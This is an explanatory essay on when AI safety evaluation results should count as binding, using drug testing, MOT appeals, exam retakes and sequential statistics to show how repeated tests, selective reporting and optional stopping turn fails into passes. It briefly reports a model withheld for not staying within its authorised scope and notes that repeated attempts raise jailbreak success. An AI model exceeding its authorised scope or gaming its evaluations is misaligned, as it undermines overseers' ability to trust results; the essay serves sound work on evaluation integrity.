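# Binding evaluation results and the problem of repeated re-evaluation

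## What makes a result binding, and the ways a test can be repeated

An assessment (or evaluation) is a test or examination whose result somebody uses to make a decision about the thing tested. Drug makers assess batches of tablets before shipping them, garages assess cars, and AI developers assess new models for abilities that could do serious harm. The assessor may be a person or body inside or outside the organisation assessed. In all these fields, people need to decide what should happen when the result is bad and somebody wants to test again.

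Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new AI model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards or to limits on development and release. The framework requires extra protections before release if a model solves 50 or more of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 53, which counts as failing. Someone at the developer then says the model got lucky on a few tasks and proposes running the test again, but the framework has no rule about repeating a test.

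OpenAI faced a similar result in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra, an unreleased model, performed so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

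If results can never be revisited, mistakes go uncorrected, but unrestricted repetition lets the assessed party select the result it prefers. It can do this without lying, in several ways. Optional stopping means deciding when to end data collection by looking at the results so far. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Opinion shopping means seeking or replacing an assessor to get a more favourable conclusion.

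### Measurement error, false passes and false fails

Tests of AI models have a lot of measurement error, so an unchanged model can score differently each time it is tested. A model picks its words partly by chance, and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) can turn a small early difference into a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not remove the spread.

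Scores on single tasks vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run at a task and 0.10 on its third. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents optimise whole programs, contains three rounds for each of eight agents. The ranking hardly changed between rounds, but the remaining noise could still change a pass-or-fail result. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have crossed a danger threshold of 35% in one round out of three.

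Other errors are the same every time, like those of a scale with a bent spring. In AI testing, they usually come from elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, budget and tuning that an assessor uses to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, and repeating the same weak test gives the same wrong result.

The error matters because a decision depends on the result. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams under a standard one-kilogram weight. An inspector who approves a scale that is really outside those limits gives a false pass, which is a pass for something that does not meet the standard. This harms shoppers, so metrologists call the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk. Rejecting a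 scale that is within the limits is a false fail, which is a fail for something that does meet the standard, and the chance of this is the producer's risk. For an AI developer, a false pass means putting a dangerous model on the market without protections, and a false fail means holding back a harmless one.

Moving the acceptance limit trades one risk for the other. The developer could set the alarm threshold at 45 tasks instead of 50, which would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones. Measuring again is also legitimate, and OIML's guide lists it alongside accepting and rejecting. However, inspectors normally follow a decision rule that they set and stated beforehand. The developer had such a rule for the score but not for repeating the test.

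### Six ways to repeat a test

Re-evaluation means any later assessment of the same thing, whether by the same method, by a new method or assessor, or after a change to the thing itself. A request to "run it again" can mean at least six different things.

| Kind | What stays the same | What is new | In the developer's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retest | Model, tasks, method | The run | The same 100 tasks, once more |
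| New sample | Model, method | The tasks | 100 fresh hacking tasks |
| Reanalysis | Model, tasks, recorded answers | Grading or statistics | A second look at the 53 solved tasks |
| Replication by others | The question | Assessor and data | An outside laboratory runs its own test |
| Appeal | Model and disputed result | The body that judges | A review board hears that the fail was wrong |
| Changed version | The test | The model | The developer retrains the model, then tests it |

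According to *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020), a study replicates an earlier one only if agreement would raise confidence in the earlier claim and disagreement would lower it. Whoever runs the study has to commit in advance to taking either outcome seriously. The definition concerns scientific studies, but it also applies to repeated evaluations. One could ask the developer's team whether a second score of 56 would make them surer that the model is dangerous. If they would then want a third run, the second was only another chance to pass.

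A retest is the weakest source of new evidence. Metrologists define it tightly. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the measurements close together in time. Under such conditions only the luck of the run can change. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out how much that is worth. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts, and split the variance of a score into two parts:

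Var(score) = (1/N) × (σ_b² + μ_w/R)

Here N is the number of tasks and R the number of runs of each task. The term σ_b² measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and μ_w measures how much its result on one task varies from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. About 80% of the problems came out the same way on all five runs, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out. Even infinitely many runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by just 14%. With the same median ratio between the two terms, the developer's score of 53 has a standard error of about 5.0 points after one run and 4.3 after infinitely many, whereas a single run on 200 tasks would reduce it to 3.5. These figures are illustrative, because Zhou and colleagues used one kind of task and a low temperature. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature.

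The calculation treats the 100 tasks as a sample of hacking tasks in general. If the developer cared only about those 100, the σ_b² term would drop out, leaving only variance that extra runs reduce. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar ones. A danger threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's list. A retest therefore adds a little evidence if both scores count, but provides none of the intended protection if the lower score replaces the higher.

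Testing a new sample reveals more than retesting the original one, and drug laboratories already distinguish the two. In the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), retesting uses another portion of the original sample, while resampling uses additional units or a new sample from the batch. With an AI model, the developer tests the whole model and samples the tasks. Ideally, the new tasks come from a holdout set, which is a set of test items that the developer keeps apart from development so that they give an unbiased measurement.

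OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. A poor score on the new flaws would have suggested that Astra had memorised answers to the first test, so the second test could have either weakened or supported the first result. OpenAI also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

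Reanalysis adds no new observations. Nosek and Errington distinguish two forms. Running the same analysis on the same data checks reproducibility, and running a different analysis on the same data checks robustness. A reproducibility check catches slips. National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report to the US National Science Foundation, ties reproducibility to having the original data and code, which outsiders seldom get for an AI test. A robustness check can change what a result means. Zhou and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier version of their paper and found that the obvious method, pooling all runs as if they were independent, gives intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With the right intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate. The developer's team might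 likewise find that a faulty grader had credited four failed attacks, which would be a real discovery. It would be worth much less if they had checked only the 53 solved tasks and not the 47 unsolved ones, where the grader could have erred the other way.

Replication by others changes both the assessor and the data, so it can expose errors that a team would keep repeating on its own equipment. But a failed replication can also mislead. Nosek and Errington describe how Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts showed that nerves signal chemically. Later attempts to repeat it, including his own, failed until researchers realised that the original frogs were winter frogs, and summer frogs respond far less. Similarly, an outside laboratory with poor elicitation may get a low score because of its own set-up, which would not refute the first result. Preregistration, a time-stamped record of the test,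 the analysis and the decision rule made before results exist, stops either side from deciding afterwards whether the second test was fair.

In an appeal, a different body checks whether the first result was right, and the thing assessed must stay as it was. For example, a driver whose car fails the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test, has 14 working days to appeal to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which rechecks the car for another full fee, according to the UK government page *Test result appeals and problems*. The driver should not repair the car until the appeal is over, because the agency could then no longer tell whether the garage was wrong. The recheck provides new evidence from a more authoritative assessor. But people have almost no reason to appeal a pass they didn't deserve, so appeals will tend to correct false fails and leave false passes in place. The agency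 slightly offsets this by also taking complaints about cars that passed when they should have failed.

A test after a repair assesses the car in its new condition, so a pass does not show that the earlier fail was wrong. *Retest after a repair*, another page of the same guide, allows a free partial retest within 10 working days if the owner leaves the car at the test centre. The same reasoning applies when AI developers retrain a model. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay reliably within its authorised scope. Tests of a retrained successor would be evidence about the successor. It is hard to decide how much a model must change to count as a new version, because a developer that alters one line of instructions and tests again is in effect repeating the old test, even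 if it calls the model new.

### Four meanings of "binding"

People who call a result binding may mean that somebody must publish it, that it must stay on the record, that it must trigger its stated consequence, or that it blocks a second assessment. In practice, a result can have some of these properties without the others.

Results often go unpublished. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks AI companies for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose who took part. OpenAI chose to publish its August finding about Astra.

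A result can stay on record after it stops having consequences. When a drug laboratory clearly identifies its own error, the retest result replaces the first one, which no longer counts against the batch. Under the FDA guidance, the laboratory must still keep all the original data and record an explanation.

A result's consequences can also stay in force while testing continues. US regulations require a manufacturer to reject finished drugs that fail their specifications. The firm may keep testing the batch to find out what went wrong, but the batch stays rejected. In August, OpenAI similarly paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, without waiting for certainty, and kept evaluating the model. For the developer with the score of 53, permission to run the test again is therefore separate from permission to delay the protections until the new score is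 in.

In the strongest sense, a binding result rules out a second assessment, but few systems outside the courts come close to this. Most set a deadline or a ground for reopening, which is a reason, named in advance, for examining a recorded result again. A binding result is therefore one that must stay on the record, must have its stated consequence, and can be displaced only on grounds fixed in advance. It need not be public, and some further testing may still be allowed.

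### Who is bound

A rule also has to bind someone, whether the assessor, the assessed party or the decision-maker, and the drug rules give each a different duty. The laboratory must hand over every individual result, including those it doubts. The manufacturer must investigate any failing result and keep a written record. The firm's quality unit decides whether to release the batch. It must reject the batch if the failure is confirmed. If the investigation is inconclusive, it may still release the batch after weighing all the results, though the FDA advises it to err on the side of caution.

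AI developers separate these roles within one company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a bad result obliges an internal Safety Advisory Group to respond. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The developer in the running case trained the model, ran the test and will decide on the release, so whoever proposed the second run may also decide whether it counts.

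## How repeated attempts turn a fail into a pass

A team that can decide whether a second run counts can usually decide the same about later runs. Suppose the developer keeps testing its unchanged model until the model scores below 50 on the hacking tasks, which is a pass, and then reports only that result. The developer's chance of getting a pass depends on p, the chance of passing on a single attempt, and k, the number of attempts.

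One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the developer gets at least one pass, so:

P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An unsafe system that passes a safety test 10% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of passing at least once in five attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. A safe system that passes 90% of the time reaches 99% with one extra attempt, so almost all the benefit of further attempts goes to unsafe systems.

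### What a reported pass is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then hears that it passed. Let S be the probability that a safe system would be reported as passing, and U the probability that an unsafe one would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader's confidence that the system is safe should now be S/(S + U). For a single attempt, that is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the developer allowed itself five attempts, S rises to almost 1 and U to 0.41, so the reader's confidence should fall to 71%.

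| Attempts allowed | Unsafe system passes at least once | Safe system passes at least once | Confidence that a system with a reported pass is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With fifty attempts nearly every system passes, so the report leaves the reader where they started.

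Readers can make this correction only if they know k. Someone who assumes a single attempt will be 90% confident in a best-of-ten result that warrants only 61% confidence. A more suspicious reader might think it equally likely that the developer made one, five or ten attempts. Averaging over those possibilities gives 71% confidence regardless of the actual number, so a developer that tested once and passed gets no more credit than one that allowed itself five attempts. Hidden repetition therefore also hurts honest developers, who have to prove how many times they tested before anyone can give their result full weight.

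The reader would learn much more from the individual results than from the number of attempts alone. In this example, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine, and each fail divides them by nine. One fail followed by one pass brings the reader back to even odds. Four fails followed by a pass leave odds of 729 to 1 against safety, although the developer could truthfully describe that record as "passed within five attempts". Five honest measurements are still useful if the developer combines them all. If the developer averaged five scores and the average passed, the reader's confidence would be about 99.8%, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. The problem is selecting the best result, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety and also inflates a published score.

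### How much the noise matters

Real attempts are rarely independent. A simple way to relax that assumption is to treat each score as a true score plus error, and to split the error in two:

Score on attempt i = T + B + E_i

T is the system's true score. B is error that stays the same across repeats of the test, for instance because the chosen tasks happen to suit the model or the elicitation is weak. E_i is the random error in run i, so it changes with each repeat.

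If B is always zero, the k-attempt formula holds exactly. If E_i is always zero, the test is deterministic, and a system that fails once will fail every time. Most tests lie between these extremes. Suppose the unsafe system's chance of passing a single attempt, before anyone has picked the tasks, is still 10%, but B accounts for half the variance of the error. If the errors are normally distributed, the system passes at least once in about 29% of cases with five attempts and 40% with ten, compared with 41% and 65% if the attempts were independent.

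This changes how much the developer with the score of 53 can gain from trying again. If its noise resembles what Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems, the luck of the run alone produces a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, compared with 5 points in total. Suppose 53 is the model's real average, both on those 100 tasks and on hacking tasks in general. The score on a rerun of the same tasks then falls below 50 about 8% of the time, and at least one of five reruns does so about 34% of the time. If the developer draws 100 fresh tasks for each attempt, these chances rise to 24% and 75%. Fresh tasks give better evidence when every result counts, but their scores also vary more by luck, so a developer that reports only its lowest score is more likely to get one below 50.

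Examiners have seen something similar in people. *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, McLachlan's review for Health Education England, describes a study by Feinberg and colleagues of candidates who retook a knowledge test. Candidates who got the identical paper did as badly on its questions as before, while those who got a parallel paper with different questions improved, because it let them show other things they knew.

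### What exam boards learned about retakes

Professional exams are the best-studied case of repeated attempts, since most boards let candidates who fail retake them. The clearest figures come from Millman's *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1989), as reported by McLachlan. A candidate whose true score is 5% below the pass mark has a 15% chance of passing on the first attempt and an 80% chance of passing within ten. The k-attempt formula also gives 80%. A candidate exactly at the pass mark has a more than 90% chance of passing within four.

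Huynh (1990), in *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted*, showed that under fairly general conditions, allowing unlimited retakes reduces the probability of a false fail to zero, while a candidate who has not mastered the subject falsely passes with probability one. This also follows from the formula, since (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows for any p above zero.

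In practice k is finite, so the size of p matters. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) describes Cha Sa-soon, a South Korean woman who passed the written part of her driving test on her 950th attempt. The test had 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question had four options, random guessing would succeed about once in 1.7 million attempts, so 950 attempts would have given her about a 1 in 1,800 chance of passing. Her scores had in fact been gradually rising. Retrying is most dangerous when a score is near the pass mark, which is also when an assessed party is most likely to ask for it.

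Even a reliable exam passes more incompetent candidates when it allows retakes. McLachlan cites a simulation by Clauser and Nungester in which 90% of candidates were competent and the exam had a reliability of 0.92, meaning that 92% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between candidates. The exam passed 20% of the incompetent candidates at the first sitting, and two resits doubled that share. A single sitting of an exam with a reliability of only 0.69 would have passed as many of them.

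One reason is that boards retest only candidates who fail, so those who pass by luck don't sit the exam again. In another simulation that McLachlan describes, 16% of candidates passed a highly reliable exam once, but only 11% passed it twice.

The group that retakes a test also contains a larger share of unsafe systems than the group that first took it. If 50 safe and 50 unsafe systems take the test with the pass rates used above, 45 safe and 5 unsafe systems pass on the first attempt, so one pass in ten is false. The remaining 5 safe and 45 unsafe systems try again, and on average 4.5 of each pass. Half of the second-round passes are therefore false, although the test has not changed. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite research that found this effect, an inflated rate of false passes, in exam sittings made up only of repeat candidates.

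The example also shows how the choice of denominator can hide the effect of repeated attempts. After both rounds, 59 of the 100 systems have passed, up from 50, but this took 150 attempts, so the pass rate per attempt has fallen from 50% to 39%. Cheng and Liu (2016), in *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts*, derived formulas for both rates and found the same pattern. As a board allows more attempts, the expected pass rate per person rises and the rate per attempt falls, even if no candidate learns anything.

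Candidates often do learn something between attempts. McManus and Ludka asked whether people who pass a resit have improved or just got luckier. They analysed 70,856 attempts by 39,335 candidates at the first part of the exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, which has no limit on attempts. A typical candidate beat their first score by about 4 points on the second attempt, 7 on the third and 9 on the fourth. They found real improvement up to the tenth attempt, but each candidate had a ceiling, and for some it was below the pass mark.

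The best argument for generous resits is that people can improve between attempts, as when a doctor who fails spends six months studying. That argument doesn't apply to retests of an AI model whose weights and instructions stay the same, because the model doesn't change between runs. A better second score comes from luck or a change in the test. The argument does apply to a changed version of the model, which may be safer.

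### Limits, higher pass marks and resubmitted lots

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent false passes on retakes, one of which is for the board to raise the pass mark with each attempt. In the example of the unsafe system, keeping its overall chance of passing at 10% across five independent attempts would require a mark that it had only a 2.1% chance of meeting on each attempt. McManus and Ludka favour exploring this approach because their data gave little support for a fixed limit on attempts, and they thought unlimited attempts were also hard to justify. But Margolis and colleagues warn that it could raise equal-protection concerns, since two candidates with the same score on the same day could get different results. This objection is much weaker for AI models, which don't have careers at stake, although a developer might object if a rival's model faced a lower pass mark.

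A board can also change which score counts. Margolis and colleagues list the average, the most recent score and the best score within a set period. These options do not protect equally well. Averaging uses the failed attempts as evidence. Counting the best score within a period only limits the number of chances. Counting the most recent score does little if candidates stop as soon as they pass, because their latest score is then always a pass.

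McLachlan prefers a limit on attempts, which he expects candidates to find fairest. He recommends at most four attempts, then at least one year (preferably two) of compulsory, targeted training, then at most two more attempts. He argues that anyone who passes on a fifth or sixth attempt without further training is probably a false pass, whereas a better score after training probably reflects real improvement. Requiring training also addresses a legal objection to permanent bans. McManus and Ludka quote a ruling on teacher assessments in the US state of Georgia, in which the court found it arbitrary to presume someone unfit for life after six failures, because no further education or experience could overturn that presumption.

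In acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to inspect goods, an inspector tests a random sample from a lot, such as a shipment of bolts, and rejects the whole lot if the sample contains too many defects. A supplier that could keep resubmitting the same bolts would eventually get them accepted by chance. The usual rule therefore lets a supplier resubmit a rejected lot only after checking every item and removing or repairing the defective ones. The second inspection then assesses a lot that the supplier has paid to improve.

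Replacing only the bad bolts in the inspector's sample would not be enough, because the sample was meant to estimate how many others there were. Training the model to fail the 53 tasks it had solved would be inadequate for the same reason. The developer would need to find out why the model could do so much hacking and reduce that ability generally before asking for another test. The comparison is imperfect, since a supplier can check every bolt but nobody can check everything a model might do.

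### Passing once and passing every time

The opposite rule is to require a pass on every attempt. A system that passes each attempt with probability p passes all k attempts with probability p^k, so an unsafe system that passes 10% of the time would pass five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. But a safe system that passes 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time, so the rule would wrongly fail it 41% of the time. The unsafe system would wrongly pass at the same rate if one success in five were enough.

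The two standards can also give the same AI models very different scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success within a family's set of tries was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

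The contrast is greater further down the ranking. For 12 representative models, at-least-once scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the at-least-once scores could not have told a dependable model from one that usually gets at least one question wrong in a family of four easy questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. The drop to 85.8% reflects both inconsistency on the same question and failure on a slightly different one, so repetition alone does not explain it.

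Whether one success should be enough depends on how many chances the system will get in use and how much harm a single failure would do. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a user who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Likewise, if a model completes a cyberattack in one try out of ten, an attacker who can run it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, so a single run in which the attack failed is weak evidence that the model is safe.

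## Stopping a test when the result looks good

A developer can benefit from luck within a single long test, rather than over several complete attempts, by stopping when the result looks good. Many researchers do this, which is called optional stopping, without realising that it changes how strong their evidence is.

The harm is easiest to see in a significance test. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might disprove. In a safety test, this should be the claim that the system does not meet the standard. The tester then calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is 5% or less, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and the system passes.

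Suppose a developer wants to show that its model complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Each trial is one request, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model fails the trial if it complies. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass 59 trials in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So 59 passes in a row are enough to reject, at the 5% significance level, the null hypothesis that the model complies with at least 5% of harmful requests.

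Now suppose the model fails once in those 59 trials. At the same 5% level, a tester may allow one failure in 93 trials or two in 124, so the team adds 34 trials, and then another 31 if it sees a second failure. Each of these tests would be sound if the team had planned only that one. But a team willing to extend the test after a failure gives a model with a 5% failure rate a 9.3% chance of passing.

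### How the error grows with each look

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated the effect for several kinds of data. With normally distributed data and a nominal 5% level, a tester who looks at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result rejects a true null hypothesis 8.3% of the time with two looks, 14.2% with five and 19.3% with ten. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. The rate for ten looks is lower because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.

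If the tester never gives up, the error rate tends to 100%. Suppose the first look comes after 100 observations. By 10,000 observations, those first 100 make up only 1% of the data, so the new result is almost independent of the old one and has its own 5% chance of a false rejection. The same happens at a million observations, so a tester who never gives up gets an unlimited number of nearly independent chances. The law of the iterated logarithm is a more exact version of this result. As the number of observations n grows, the test statistic keeps making swings of about √(2 ln ln n), which eventually exceed any fixed limit.

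These swings grow very slowly, so capping the number of observations makes a big difference to the false rejection rate. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reproduced the 1969 calculation for coin-toss data by simulation, with a test after every toss. The false rejection rate was about 17% by 50 tosses, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150.

Psychologists took up the problem after Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated their colleagues' practices in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). In one simulation, a researcher compares two groups of 20 people and, if the difference isn't significant, adds 10 people to each group and tests once more. The extra test raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests after every addition, up to 50, gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additions gives 12.7%.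 Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at their data.

Simmons and colleagues asked authors to choose a stopping rule before collecting any data and to report it. The rule can be as arbitrary as "until the end of the semester", as long as the results can't influence it. Stopping a safety test early because the model is failing can raise the chance of a false fail but not of a false pass, so a developer could sensibly allow early stops when the model is failing and forbid them when it is passing.

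### Planned looks with stricter limits

Medical researchers cannot always wait for the planned end of a trial, because patients may be dying on the worse treatment. So they plan their looks at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a tester who looks ten times can keep the overall error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value of 1.07% or less at every look. He also wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks.

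Stuart Pocock's 1977 design likewise uses the same limit throughout. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start out extremely strict and relax as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the two designs require these p-values:

| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
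| 40% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop a trial early, but a trial that runs to the end must meet a much stricter threshold than in an ordinary test. The O'Brien–Fleming design almost rules out a very early stop, and its final threshold is only slightly stricter than an ordinary test's. It seems the better choice for declaring an AI model safe, because passing a model too soon does more harm than passing it late.

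Both designs assume that the tester knows the schedule in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this assumption. The tester fixes in advance how much of the 5% error rate (alpha) will be available at each stage. Under the simplest plan, the available amount grows in proportion to the data. If the first look comes at 30% of the planned data, the tester sets the limit so that a false rejection at that look has a 1.5% probability. A second look at 60% releases another 1.5%, and the final look gets the remaining 2%. The tester can add or move looks, but must not time them according to the results.

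### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Alpha spending still needs a planned maximum, which a developer testing an AI model may not have. E-values do not need one. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains them as winnings in a betting game. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair or slightly unfavourable to the tester, who should not expect to gain money with any strategy. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

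Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. This follows from the game being fair. If a bettor who starts with 1 dollar and quits on reaching 20 had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, they would leave with more than 1 dollar on average, and the game would not be fair. A tester who stops at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, no matter how many times they check the result.

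In the example of the harmful requests, the developer could bet that the true failure rate is 1% against the null hypothesis that it is 5% or more. The evidence starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

- After a clean trial, multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
- If it reaches 20, stop and declare a pass.

If the model fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the model fails more often, the average is below 1.

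A model with no failures passes after 73 trials, compared with 59 in the fixed-size test, since 1.042^73 is just over 20. The test needs 14 more trials because it lets the evaluator check the result after every trial. It also no longer ends at the first failure. Each failure divides the evidence by five, and the model needs about 39 more clean trials to make up for it.

This flexibility can help good models a lot. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, so the fixed test would often wrongly reject it. The sequential test would eventually pass it, after an average of about 120 trials. A model with a 5% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing, even if the developer kept testing it forever.

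A drawback of this bet is that evidence grows in the long run only if the true failure rate is below about 2.5%. A model with a rate of 3% meets the standard, but the test may never show that it does. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses ratios of the same form and also offers a version that updates the assumed failure rate as results come in. The tester may change the bet this way as often as they like, but only before seeing the next result.

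The developer should also decide what happens if testing continues after the evidence reaches 20. If the 74th trial were a failure, the evidence would drop to about 4. The pass would still be within the 5% error guarantee, because the guarantee covers the highest value the evidence ever reaches. But a reader who wants to know how safe the model now looks should use the lower figure.

### The dispute over whether stopping rules matter

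Some statisticians think adjusting for the stopping rule is a mistake. For example, two assessors might each record 92 clean trials followed by one failure. The first had planned to run exactly 93 trials, and the second had planned to continue until a failure occurred. The first assessor's p-value is 5.0% and the second's is 0.9%, although they saw the same results. The values differ because a p-value depends on results that were possible but did not occur, and the two plans made different results possible.

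This conflicts with the likelihood principle. As Chugg and colleagues define it, two data sets carry the same evidence if their likelihood functions are proportional. The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for every possible failure rate. For both assessors, it is proportional to θ(1 − θ)^92, where θ is the failure rate. The data are 8.9 times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 5%, whatever either assessor had planned.

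Bayesians reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They multiply their prior beliefs by the likelihood, and the stopping rule doesn't affect the result because it depends only on data they have already taken into account. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended this view with a simulation, which *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated and extended. Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior. Each one stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other, so the odds were still accurate despite the optional stopping.

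Critics replied that a tester could keep sampling until the data supported a conclusion chosen in advance. Armitage gave the example of a Bayesian who estimates an average with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. The Bayesian's 95% interval is then identical to the ordinary confidence interval. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a tester who keeps sampling is certain to reach a point where that interval excludes the true value.

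This cannot happen if the null hypothesis is a single exact value and the reader gives it a prior probability above zero. The likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis is then an e-value, so if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k. In 1963, D. Kerridge used this kind of bound to show how rarely a Bayesian can be misled. If a reader starts at even odds and the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the reader ever gives it a probability of 5% or less is at most 1 in 19, whatever the stopping rule.

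But safety standards usually concern a range of values, such as "the failure rate is 5% or more", and the bound then holds only on average over the reader's prior for that range. Suppose a reader compares a rate of 1% with all rates from 5% to 100%, treating each of those rates as equally likely. Just 12 clean trials make the data more than 20 times as probable under the 1% rate, because most models in the range would already have failed. But a model with a rate of exactly 5% gets 12 clean trials 54% of the time. De Heide and Grünwald found related problems with the default priors that researchers use for convenience, and concluded that only someone whose prior expresses their beliefs can ignore the stopping rule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, likewise treats Bayesian immunity to stopping rules as folklore that holds only under specific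 conditions. In a safety test, the assessed party may choose both the prior and the moment to stop, which is a good reason to insist on a guarantee that also covers borderline models.

Both sides agree that withholding data matters. In a critical review of Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that the stopping rule was irrelevant so long as the investigator fairly reported all the observations. If the developer withholds some, a Bayesian can no longer use the likelihood of the published trials alone, and also needs the probability that the developer would have published those trials. That probability depends on how many runs the developer made and how it chose among them.

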